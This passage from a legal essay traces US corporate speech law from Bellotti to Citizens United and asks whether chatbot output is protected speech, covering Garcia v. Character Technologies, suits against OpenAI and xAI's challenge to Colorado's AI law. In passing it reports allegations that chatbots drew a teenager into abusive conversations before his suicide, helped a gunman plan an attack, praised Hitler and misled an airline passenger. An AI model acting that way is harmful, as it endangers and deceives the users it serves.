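Two years later the Court applied the idea to politics. Massachusetts legislators had repeatedly asked voters to amend the state constitution to allow a graduated income tax. A criminal statute barred banks and business corporations from spending money to influence a referendum unless the question materially affected their business. After companies twice persuaded state judges that an income tax did affect them, the legislature amended the statute so that a question solely about taxing individuals could never qualify for the exception. A company that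 broke the law faced a fine of up to $50,000, and its officers faced up to a year in prison.

Two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to campaign against the tax in 1976, and sued when the state's attorney general, Francis Bellotti, said he would enforce the statute. Massachusetts's highest court ruled against them because of how it understood corporate personhood. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *First Nat. Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the state judges started from the corporation's status as a Fourteenth Amendment "person" whose property the Constitution protects. They concluded that its speech rights came from its property rights, and so covered only issues that affected its property.

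The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the state judges had "posed the wrong question" when they asked whether corporations have First Amendment rights and how far those rights match a human being's. The right question, he wrote, was whether the statute restricted speech that the amendment was meant to protect. He concluded that debate on a tax referendum was plainly protected speech, and that its value in informing the public did not depend on whether the speaker was a company or an individual.

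Powell's change of question also shifted the burden of proof. The state court had required a company to show first that it held the right, but Powell presumed that the speech was protected and required Massachusetts to show a compelling reason for restricting it. The state argued that rich companies would drown out everyone else, but it had no evidence that this had happened in its referendums. It also said it wanted to protect shareholders who disagreed with management. Powell doubted this because the statute let companies lobby legislators with the same shareholders' money, exempted labour unions and business trusts, and would have stopped a company from campaigning even if every shareholder approved.

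Powell may have chosen this approach because he lacked the votes for another. *Inside the Bellotti Court* (Lee, 2021) uses the papers of five justices to reconstruct how the opinion developed. None of Powell's colleagues would join an opinion that gave companies the same First Amendment rights as individuals or the press, so he emphasized the speech itself and the audience's interest in hearing it. This compromise was meant to hold five votes together, but its principle could apply to nearly any source of speech, and AI companies have since relied on it to defend chatbot output.

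### The dissents in Bellotti

Justice Byron White, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, accepted that the First Amendment covered corporate communications but thought it protected them less. He argued that people speak partly to express and develop themselves, and that a company that exists to make money does neither. Listeners would also lose little if the company were silenced, because its managers, shareholders and customers could still say the same things at their own expense. White wrote that states had given corporations limited liability and perpetual life to help them build up wealth for economic purposes, and that states could stop them from using that wealth to dominate politics.

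White also disputed Powell's account of the evidence. In the state's 1972 referendum on a graduated tax, the main committee against it raised about $120,000, mostly from large corporate contributions, while the only committee in favour raised about $7,000. Powell answered that voters had rejected the tax again in 1976, when companies could not spend anything.

In a dissent that no other justice joined, Justice William Rehnquist complained that the Court had made corporations persons in *Santa Clara* "with neither argument nor discussion". He still regarded *Riggs* as the general rule. By his count, the Court had made exceptions only for publishers, broadcasters and the NAACP. He argued that a corporation should have the rights its purpose requires. A newspaper company needs freedom of the press, and any business needs protection for its property, but a bank can operate without taking part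 in politics.

Rehnquist's test can be applied to a mixed group of organisations, but only if a court can identify each one's purpose. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who joined the majority, pointed out that large media companies own other kinds of businesses and that companies outside the media also publish, so judges would struggle to tell the two apart. He also thought that a government list of who counted as the press would resemble the licensing systems that the First Amendment was meant to end.

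O'Kelley (1979) thought that the Court had reached the right result but that the reasoning in the various opinions was seriously flawed. The legal scholar Daniel Greenwood later objected that the Court had turned a guarantee of freedom for human beings into protection for disembodied "speech". That is a fair description, and it explains why the reasoning extends so easily to other kinds of speakers. Judges can apply it without agreeing on anything about the speaker.

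### Advertising and forced speech

*Bellotti* concerned political speech, which gets the strongest protection. The Court set a weaker standard for advertising in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from running advertisements that promoted the use of electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage ended. Powell, again writing for the Court, set out four steps for judging limits on commercial speech:

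1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than the interest requires.

New York passed the first three steps and failed the fourth. Saving energy was a substantial interest, and less advertising would probably reduce demand. But the ban also covered advertisements for efficient equipment such as heat pumps, which might have reduced consumption, and the regulator had not shown that a narrower rule would fail. The utility won 8–1. In 1989 the Court relaxed the fourth step, which now requires a reasonable fit between the rule and its aim rather than the least restrictive rule possible. The *Central Hudson* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny, and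 a regulator can satisfy it with good evidence and a carefully drawn rule.

The audience argument was less helpful when a company wanted to stay silent. Pacific Gas and Electric sent a newsletter with its bills to more than three million California customers. The state's regulator decided that the spare space in the envelopes belonged to the customers, and allowed a consumer group that often opposed the company's rates to use it four times a year. If the First Amendment's purpose was to inform the audience, the order looked like an improvement, because customers would hear from both sides.

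The company nevertheless won in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), by five votes to three and without a majority opinion. Powell, writing for four justices, argued that companies as well as individuals may choose what not to say. He tried to base this on the audience's interests, reasoning that a company might avoid controversial subjects if speaking about them meant carrying its opponents' replies. That explains only part of the result, because Powell also objected to making the company associate with views it rejected, which is an interest of the speaker. Rehnquist replied in dissent that the freedom not to speak protects a person's conscience, and that to credit a corporation with such a mind was "to confuse metaphor with reality".

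Companies have no general right to keep quiet. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Court let states require factual and uncontroversial disclosures about the terms of a service if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. Much of the later litigation over warning labels and company reports has been about whether a law is more like the rule in *Zauderer* or the order in *Pacific Gas*.

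### Spending on candidates

In *Bellotti*, Powell had expressly set aside elections for public office because spending on a candidate, unlike spending on a referendum, can create a political debt. Michigan barred corporations from spending their general funds to support or oppose candidates for state office, though they could raise money for this through separate political funds. The Michigan Chamber of Commerce, which represented thousands of business corporations according to the American Constitution Society's *Beyond Citizens United* (2010), challenged the ban after planning a newspaper advertisement for a candidate.

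The Chamber lost by six votes to three in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the First Amendment covered the Chamber's speech even though it was a corporation, and it applied strict scrutiny. But it accepted that Michigan had a compelling interest in preventing companies from turning wealth gathered with the help of the corporate form into political influence. White had made a similar argument in his *Bellotti* dissent.

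*Austin* lasted twenty years. In 2008 Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer a critical film about Hillary Clinton on cable television during the presidential primaries. Federal law prohibited corporations and unions from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate in the 30 days before a primary. The Court could have ruled narrowly, for example by holding that the law did not cover films that viewers ordered. Instead it asked for a second argument on whether to overrule *Austin*, and in January 2010 it overruled the decision by five votes to four.

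Justice Anthony Kennedy used both of the earlier arguments for corporate speech rights. He described corporations as "associations of citizens", as the Court had in effect treated the NAACP, and he repeated from *Bellotti* that political speech does not lose its value because it comes from a corporation. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that corporations "have no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires", but Kennedy's reasoning did not require them to have any.

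The ruling in *Citizens United* was narrower than its reputation. It left in place the federal ban on direct corporate contributions to candidates, and eight justices upheld the law's requirement that sponsors of political broadcasts disclose who they are. The Court also did not hold to Kennedy's statement that government may not distinguish between speakers. In 2012, in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, it affirmed without a full opinion a decision that upheld a ban on election spending by foreign nationals living in the United States. The speaker's identity was enough to justify the ban, even though American voters might find a foreign resident's views informative. A legislature could try to defend limits on other kinds of speakers in a similar way.

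### Privacy and religion under statutes

Congress can also give corporations rights by statute, and the extent of those rights depends on the statute's wording. AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it might have overcharged the government under a programme for schools, and a trade association of its competitors asked to see the agency's file. The Freedom of Information Act exempts some law enforcement records whose release would invade "personal privacy". The Act defines "person" to include corporations, so AT&T argued that "personal" must include them too.

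In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), all eight participating justices rejected the company's claim to "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an adjective's meaning often differs from that of its noun, as "corny" has little to do with corn, and that people ordinarily use "personal" to mean the opposite of business. A separate exemption still protected trade secrets, so AT&T lost only the claim that it could be embarrassed as a human being can.

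A statutory definition of "person" helped the company in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to a federal rule that required its employee health plan to cover certain contraceptives. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 protects "a person's exercise of religion", and the federal Dictionary Act defines "person" to include corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the company could claim an exemption.

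The definition allowed Hobby Lobby to bring its claim, but Justice Samuel Alito then justified the result by the religious liberty of the Green family, who owned the company. Winkler notes in *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* that the Greens would surely insist they were separate from the company if a customer slipped in one of its shops and sued. Chief Justice Taney had made the same complaint about the banks in 1839. The pattern continued in *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), about a baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Lee (2020) points out in *Conscience of Corporations* that the question in the petition to the Supreme Court concerned the rights of the owner, Jack Phillips, and left out the fact that his bakery was a corporation.

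Congress could repeal the 1993 Act or amend the Dictionary Act, but it could not overturn *Citizens United* by passing a statute. The Dictionary Act's definition of "person" covers companies, associations, firms, partnerships and individuals, but does not mention software.

### How much personhood mattered

After *Citizens United*, protesters carried signs saying that corporations are not people, and campaigners proposed an amendment to reserve constitutional rights for "natural persons only". The speech cases mostly support Winkler's view that personhood has more often led courts to deny companies rights than to grant them. Harlan denied companies liberty because they were artificial persons, and the Massachusetts judges limited corporate speech for a related reason. Powell and Kennedy ruled for companies without relying on personhood.

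*Grosjean* fits his account less well. Sutherland needed the newspaper companies to be "persons" because the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause protects only persons against the states, and the same clause applied in *Bellotti*. Powell could treat personhood as a side issue partly because earlier companies had already won it, and he noted in a footnote that it had been settled for almost a century. The companies in *Bellotti* were also legal persons under state law, so they could own the money they wanted to spend and sue when the attorney general threatened them. An entity that was not a legal person for any purpose could do neither.

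Such an entity could still benefit from someone else's lawsuit. The customers in *Virginia Pharmacy* won without asserting any right of the pharmacists, and a listener could in principle do the same for speech whose source had no rights. A law that only denied personhood to the source would not defeat that claim, because the plaintiff would be a human asking to hear the speech. An amendment reserving rights for natural persons might likewise change less than its supporters expect, because shareholders and voters are natural persons.

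The listener would control the case, however, and could drop it. A listener's right also gives the source no privacy or freedom to stay silent, and it does not stop an owner from switching the source off. For example, customers in Virginia could not force pharmacists to advertise their prices, even after pharmacists became free to do so in 1976.

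## Whether chatbot output is protected speech

In *Bellotti*, Justice Powell asked whether a law restricted speech and paid little attention to who was speaking. This approach worked because nobody doubted that a campaign against a tax was speech. It is less clear that a chatbot's output is speech. People wrote the advertisements, newsletters and films in the earlier cases, but nobody at an AI company writes or reads a chatbot's answer before the user sees it.

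AI companies now invoke the First Amendment against families who sue them over deaths and against states that regulate them. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, courts had not definitively decided by July 2026 whether chatbot output is protected speech.

### Four claims about the same words

If a state banned chatbots from discussing a ballot measure, lawyers could challenge the law with four different claims, which they often conflate.

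| Claim | Who holds the right | Must the AI be a legal person? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI speaks | The AI | Yes | Courts treat AI systems as objects |
| The developer speaks through the AI | The developer | No | Nobody at the company chose the particular words |
| Users have a right to receive the output | The users | No | The output may first have to count as speech |
| Code or weights are speech | Whoever publishes them | No | Software also does things, which government may regulate |

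Only the claim that the AI itself speaks depends on AI personhood. To challenge a state law, an AI system would have to be one of the "persons" that the Fourteenth Amendment protects. The other claims rely on rights that people and companies already have.

Users can also be speakers, for example when they draft a letter to a newspaper with a chatbot's help. In a joint court brief, the digital rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology stressed the human choices behind chatbot output. They warned that judges who picture a chatbot as a talking robot may overlook those choices.

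The closest precedent on whether an AI has its own right to free speech is a case about a talking cat. In the 1980s, the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat asked passers-by in Augusta, Georgia, for contributions, and the city made them buy a business licence. They sued, partly on free speech grounds. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) recounts that the federal appeals court refused to consider Blackie's own right to free speech because a cat "cannot be considered a 'person'". The ruling is some authority against a chatbot that claims its own right to free speech, but it does not address whether people have a right to hear what a chatbot says.

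### Code and weights

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it treated posting the software online as an export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules because he wanted to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they did. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein*, but it has no force as a precedent.

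In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. A year later, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* showed how limited this protection may be. A hacker magazine had violated federal law by posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court agreed that the code was speech. But the law was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it conveyed, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order to take the program down.

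The reasoning in *Junger* suits source code better than weights. A programmer can read source code and learn a method from it, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Researchers who study the inside of models would have the best claim, because they learn from published weights. If a state restricted weights because of what the model could do, a court following *Corley* would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny. The claim is also of little use to a company that keeps its weights secret, since it isn't publishing them.

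### Moody v. NetChoice

AI developers rely more on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade association, sued. The Court set aside the lower courts' rulings in both cases because those courts had not considered everything the laws might cover.

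Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applied to the platforms' main feeds. She wrote that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. She drew on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court let the organisers of a Boston parade decide who could march in it. A state may not change the mix of posts because it would prefer a different balance. Kagan did not decide whether the same reasoning covers a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour.

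Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, called this part of the opinion dicta because the Court had decided only that the lower courts should redo their analysis. His argument had merit, but it may not matter, since lower courts rarely refuse to follow the Supreme Court's dicta.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but also wrote a separate opinion. She contrasted an algorithm that carries out a standard its owners have set with one that leaves the judgment to a machine. In her example, a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, determines which posts are hateful. Barrett asked whether a human with First Amendment rights had made an expressive choice. She didn't answer the question, no other justice joined her opinion, and her example concerned removing posts, not writing them. Within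 a year, a trial judge relied on her opinion in a case about a chatbot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after talking for months with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that characters based on *Game of Thrones* had drawn him into sexual and abusive conversations that led to anxiety, depression and his death. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court for wrongful death and negligence, among other claims. She also sued its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology.

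Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit before either side gathered evidence. It argued mainly that the First Amendment protects an audience's right to receive speech, whatever its source. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in *Citizens United* that the amendment is written in terms of "speech, not speakers". It also cited cases in which courts had dismissed similar suits against media companies. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes the company's warning that Garcia's demands would "violate the rights of millions of C.AI users".

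This argument avoided any claim that a chatbot has rights, but it was an awkward use of the listener's right. The customers in *Virginia Pharmacy* had sued to obtain information they wanted, whereas here a company invoked its users' rights to defeat a suit brought on behalf of one of them. When the Supreme Court let the NAACP assert its members' rights in 1958, it relied on the close match between the association's interests and theirs. An app maker's interests match a teenage customer's much less closely.

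Garcia's lawyers answered that words are speech only if someone means to communicate something by them. They cited *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the flag-burning case, in which the Court asked whether the protester intended to convey a particular message. They argued that LLMs have no intentions in the human sense. The company replied that this test applies to conduct such as burning a flag, not to words.

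On 21 May 2025, Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage of the case. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts had protected, but Conway thought it had not explained the comparison. She wrote in the order, quoted by Courthouse News, that her decision depended on how the chatbot resembled protected media, not on whether it did. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, she drew on Barrett's opinion in *Moody* for the idea that AI output may not reflect any human's expressive intent.

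In effect, Conway added a step before the question in *Bellotti*. She first wanted the company to show that there was any speech for its users to receive.

Conway's order left open whether LLM output is speech, although Courthouse News wrote that she had said LLMs "are not speech". MLex reported that she expected the company to support its position with evidence later in the case. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, contrasts her scepticism with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive.

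AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) faults her for following Justice Barrett's separate opinion instead of *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where a majority of the Court held that video games are speech because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue. The free speech group FIRE made a similar complaint in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). *Brown* does carry more weight than the question Barrett raised. But people wrote the dialogue in the games the Court was considering, so the case does not settle whether dialogue generated by a chatbot is speech.

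A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, so Character Technologies asked for permission, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. As a result, no appellate court ruled in the case, and Conway's order doesn't bind other judges because it came from a trial court. The Southern Pacific had likewise settled the San Mateo case before the Supreme Court decided it.

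### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in two other cases about deaths. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his suicide. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit pleaded that the parents' claims would restrain protected speech. In the same answer, OpenAI argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and that the boy had got around its safeguards. Listing a defence in an answer preserves it for later without requiring the judge to rule on it immediately. Schneier, writing in November 2026, mentions no ruling on the First Amendment defence.

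The other dispute follows a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow told the court that the First Amendment did not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review described the case as still in its early stages. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed a second suit by late August.

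These cases may never answer the speech question. If a judge finds that OpenAI had no duty to prevent the shooting, the case would end under ordinary negligence law, without a constitutional ruling. Even if a court found that the output was speech, the case could continue. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, although a book is plainly speech. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. An AI developer would not concede that, and its lack of intent would help its defense, whereas in *Garcia* the lack of human intent was the argument against calling the output speech at all.

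### xAI v. Colorado

In Colorado, a developer used the First Amendment to challenge a law before the state could enforce it. Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in how a system affected groups. They also had to publish a summary of how they managed that risk and report problems to the state's attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000. The law exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

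xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. It based its speech argument on how developers build a model. They choose the training data, write examples of good answers, and tell human raters what to reward. They then add standing instructions, called system prompts, and filters that block some answers. To show how such choices affect output, xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) imagines a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets. By training a model on selected data, the developer could change its answer about the best basketball player from Denver's Jokić to Oklahoma City's Gilgeous-Alexander.

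xAI then argued that every choice it makes in developing its model, Grok, is "an expressive act protected by the First Amendment". Compliance would mean changing the training data, retraining the model or adding restrictions, so Colorado would be changing the company's message. xAI relied on *Moody*, *Hurley* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she rejected. If a court accepted this argument in full, almost any order to retrain a model would restrict speech.

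xAI also made a claim on behalf of its users, who it said would receive only "government-approved, sanitized versions" of Grok's answers. It argued, citing *Bellotti*, that the speaker need not have First Amendment rights. It further objected to the required disclosures as compelled speech. *Zauderer* allows states to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but xAI argued that experts disagree deeply about how to judge the risk of discrimination, according to PPC Land (2026).

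Inserra (2026), in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, supports the company and compares a developer's choices to those of a newspaper's editorial board. The comparison fits some choices well. For example, one of Grok's system prompts tells the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it can support them well, and a state that banned this instruction would be interfering with an editorial policy. The comparison fits less well when an employer uses Grok to screen job applications, because antidiscrimination law has long governed hiring decisions, even though employers make them with words. The word "every" is also broad, since a developer may change a model just to make it faster or cheaper.

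xAI's own description of Grok causes a further difficulty. The company says that its choices reflect a "viewpoint-driven philosophy", which supports a speech claim. But it also calls Grok a "disinterested pursuit of truth" that answers only to evidence and reason. The two are compatible if a commitment to evidence counts as a viewpoint. Still, the more Grok resembles a neutral instrument, the less its answers look like xAI's own message.

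On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case, and the court allowed it. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the department relied only on equal protection and did not adopt the speech argument. It argued that the law forced companies to discriminate in order to even out statistics and allowed them to discriminate for the sake of diversity. The federal government could therefore win without agreeing that building a model is speech, a position that might later limit its own power to regulate AI.

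Colorado then agreed to pause enforcement of the law, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement. xAI would ask for a preliminary injunction or file an amended complaint within 28 days after the state adopted new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that on 14 May the state repealed the act and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. Companies must comply with the new law from 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing for 26 October on rules to implement it. Enforcement was still suspended and xAI's case was continuing.

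xAI can't take all the credit for the repeal. The governor had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, the attorney general had called it "really problematic", and a state working group had proposed dropping the duty to prevent discrimination three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit and the Justice Department's support probably made a rewrite more urgent. In any event, the pause spared the court from having to decide whether building Grok is an expressive act.

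xAI has brought similar challenges elsewhere, including one to a California law on disclosing training data. In July 2026 it sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed, but an appeals court could uphold that decision without reaching the First Amendment.

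### The case for protecting output

The best-known academic defence of AI speech is *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. They accept that current AI programs have no constitutional rights. They argue for protecting output partly for the sake of the programs' creators, but mostly for users, who have rights both to listen and to speak.

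In *AI + 1A*, Corbin Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, expands the argument about listeners by reviewing decades of Supreme Court decisions on the right to receive information. The most useful is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted a Chinese magazine, won because the law burdened his own First Amendment rights. xAI cites the case because the foreign publishers had no such rights.

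A state might reply that users have a right only to the output that remains after it regulates the developer. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. The Court reasoned that booksellers liable for books they had not examined would stock fewer of them, leaving the public less to read. The decision therefore protected readers by protecting their supplier. But the Court objected to punishing a bookseller who did not know what the book contained, so *Smith* is less helpful to a developer that knows its product is hurting people and leaves it unchanged.

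Barthold also defends developers' editorial control and rejects Barrett's suggestion that a human must make an expressive choice about each output. He thinks most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors, would face strict scrutiny and fail. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold adds that a chatbot's output can be speech even if the chatbot is a product, because books and films are products too. A court could still hold a developer liable for features other than the words, such as missing age checks.

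### The case against

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that protected speech requires a communication from someone who has rights. Video game designers have a story to tell, but developers build a language model to produce almost anything, including ideas that neither they nor the user has thought of or would endorse. On this view, a chatbot's answer is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. Salib was concerned with safety laws, such as those against models that could help someone start an epidemic. He would still give output some protection, though less than speech receives, because people use it to learn and to express themselves.

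The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring Garcia's suit, also argues that chatbot output is not speech. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported Garcia with a comparison to copyright, which does not protect work without a human author. The comparison is suggestive, but copyright exists to reward authors, whereas the First Amendment also serves readers, who may want a text no matter who or what produced it.

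Salib's argument is strong against the claim that developers speak through their models, because a developer can predict the general character of a model's answers but does not choose most of them in any ordinary sense. The argument is weaker against the claim that listeners have a right to receive those answers, because *Lamont* shows that listeners can have such a right even when the source has no speech rights. But people wrote the Chinese magazine in *Lamont*, so the case does not show that the right covers material without an author. The same limit applies to the other cases Barthold cites, which involve human-made material such as leaflets, films and advertisements.

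Barthold's best argument is that if output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor while letting them praise him. That would be an obvious attempt to control what people read, and a test that allows it must be wrong. But courts could strike down such a law without fully protecting all output. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that even when government may ban a whole category of speech, such as threats or libel, it may not ban only the examples whose viewpoint it dislikes. A court that extended this rule to chatbots could reject the ban on criticism and still let states require a chatbot to stop encouraging a suicidal teenager to end their life.

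### Speech when regulated, a machine when sued

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, accuses AI companies of inconsistency. They call a chatbot's words protected speech when a state or an injured person tries to hold them responsible, but when the words cause harm, they blame the machine or the user, or say that no sensible person would have relied on the product. Schneier thinks that words no person chose are a product, and that the company that built the model should be responsible for them.

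Schneier's examples include xAI, which told the Colorado court that Grok's outputs are protected speech. After Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model. Google spent years telling American courts that its search results were its own opinion, but when a Minnesota company sued it for defamation over an AI-generated summary, Google answered that the system had only summarised the web. In a 2024 case before a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger, as if the chatbot were a legal person that could answer for itself. This was closer to a claim of AI personhood than anything the developers have argued. The tribunal rejected it and ordered the airline to pay a small sum to the customer it had misled.

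The charge of inconsistency fairly describes the industry, but it doesn't prove that any one company has contradicted itself in court. Air Canada was not claiming free speech. American procedure also lets a defendant plead inconsistent defences, and OpenAI can consistently say both that ChatGPT's output is speech and that the company did not cause a death. Newspapers do much the same when they claim freedom of the press and deny that a false story was their fault.

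The two positions do conflict when a developer says that the output is its own message, because a speaker who claims a message is normally responsible for it too. If xAI persuades a court that Grok's answers express its editorial judgment, anyone Grok later defames can cite that ruling against xAI. A company that relies only on its users' right to listen avoids this problem because it doesn't have to claim the output as its own speech.

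## Developers' property claims over data and models

Developers' property claims concern the model itself and the materials that went into it, whereas their speech claims mostly concern what the model produces. Companies have made property claims since the Bank of the United States sued over its two boxes of silver. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that rule to the states. To rely on this rule, a developer has to show that it owned the property and that the government took it.

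### What a developer owns

A model consists of several assets, and the law protects each of them differently.

| Asset | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Copyright and trade secrecy | Rivals may write their own program that does the same job |
| Weights | Trade secrecy and control of the computers that store them | Copyright may not cover numbers that no human wrote |
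| Training data | Contracts, licences and some copyright | Other people own much of the content |
| Knowledge of how to choose and clean data | Trade secrecy | Rivals may work it out for themselves |

Trade secrecy matters most for a company that keeps its weights private. Under California and federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI says it protects its secrets by having employees sign confidentiality agreements, letting them open only the datasets they need and only while a project lasts, and staging mock security breaches.

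Trade secret protection is limited and easy to lose. xAI gave up any secrecy in the weights of its first model, Grok-1, when it published them in March 2024. The protection also applies only against people who obtain or use a secret improperly. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly getting its secrets through former xAI employees, but a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information.

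### When the government has to pay

The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their health and safety research, and Congress let the agency publish much of it and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets were property, but held that compensation depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing research submitted in those years could be a taking. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the agency might disclose it and accepted this in exchange for permission to sell, so they had no claim.

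The Court refused Monsanto an injunction against the disclosure, even for the years when the company had a good claim, because it could sue the federal government for money afterwards.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gives stronger protection to physical goods. A federal programme to keep raisin prices up required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one season. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them. The Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land, however good its reasons. The government had cited *Monsanto* to argue that growers accepted the condition when they chose to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts answered that selling raisins was not a special privilege for the government to grant, and that a case about hazardous chemicals was hardly relevant. An AI developer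 would want a court to treat its model as ordinary property, like the raisins, while a regulator would argue that it was closer to a hazardous product like a pesticide.

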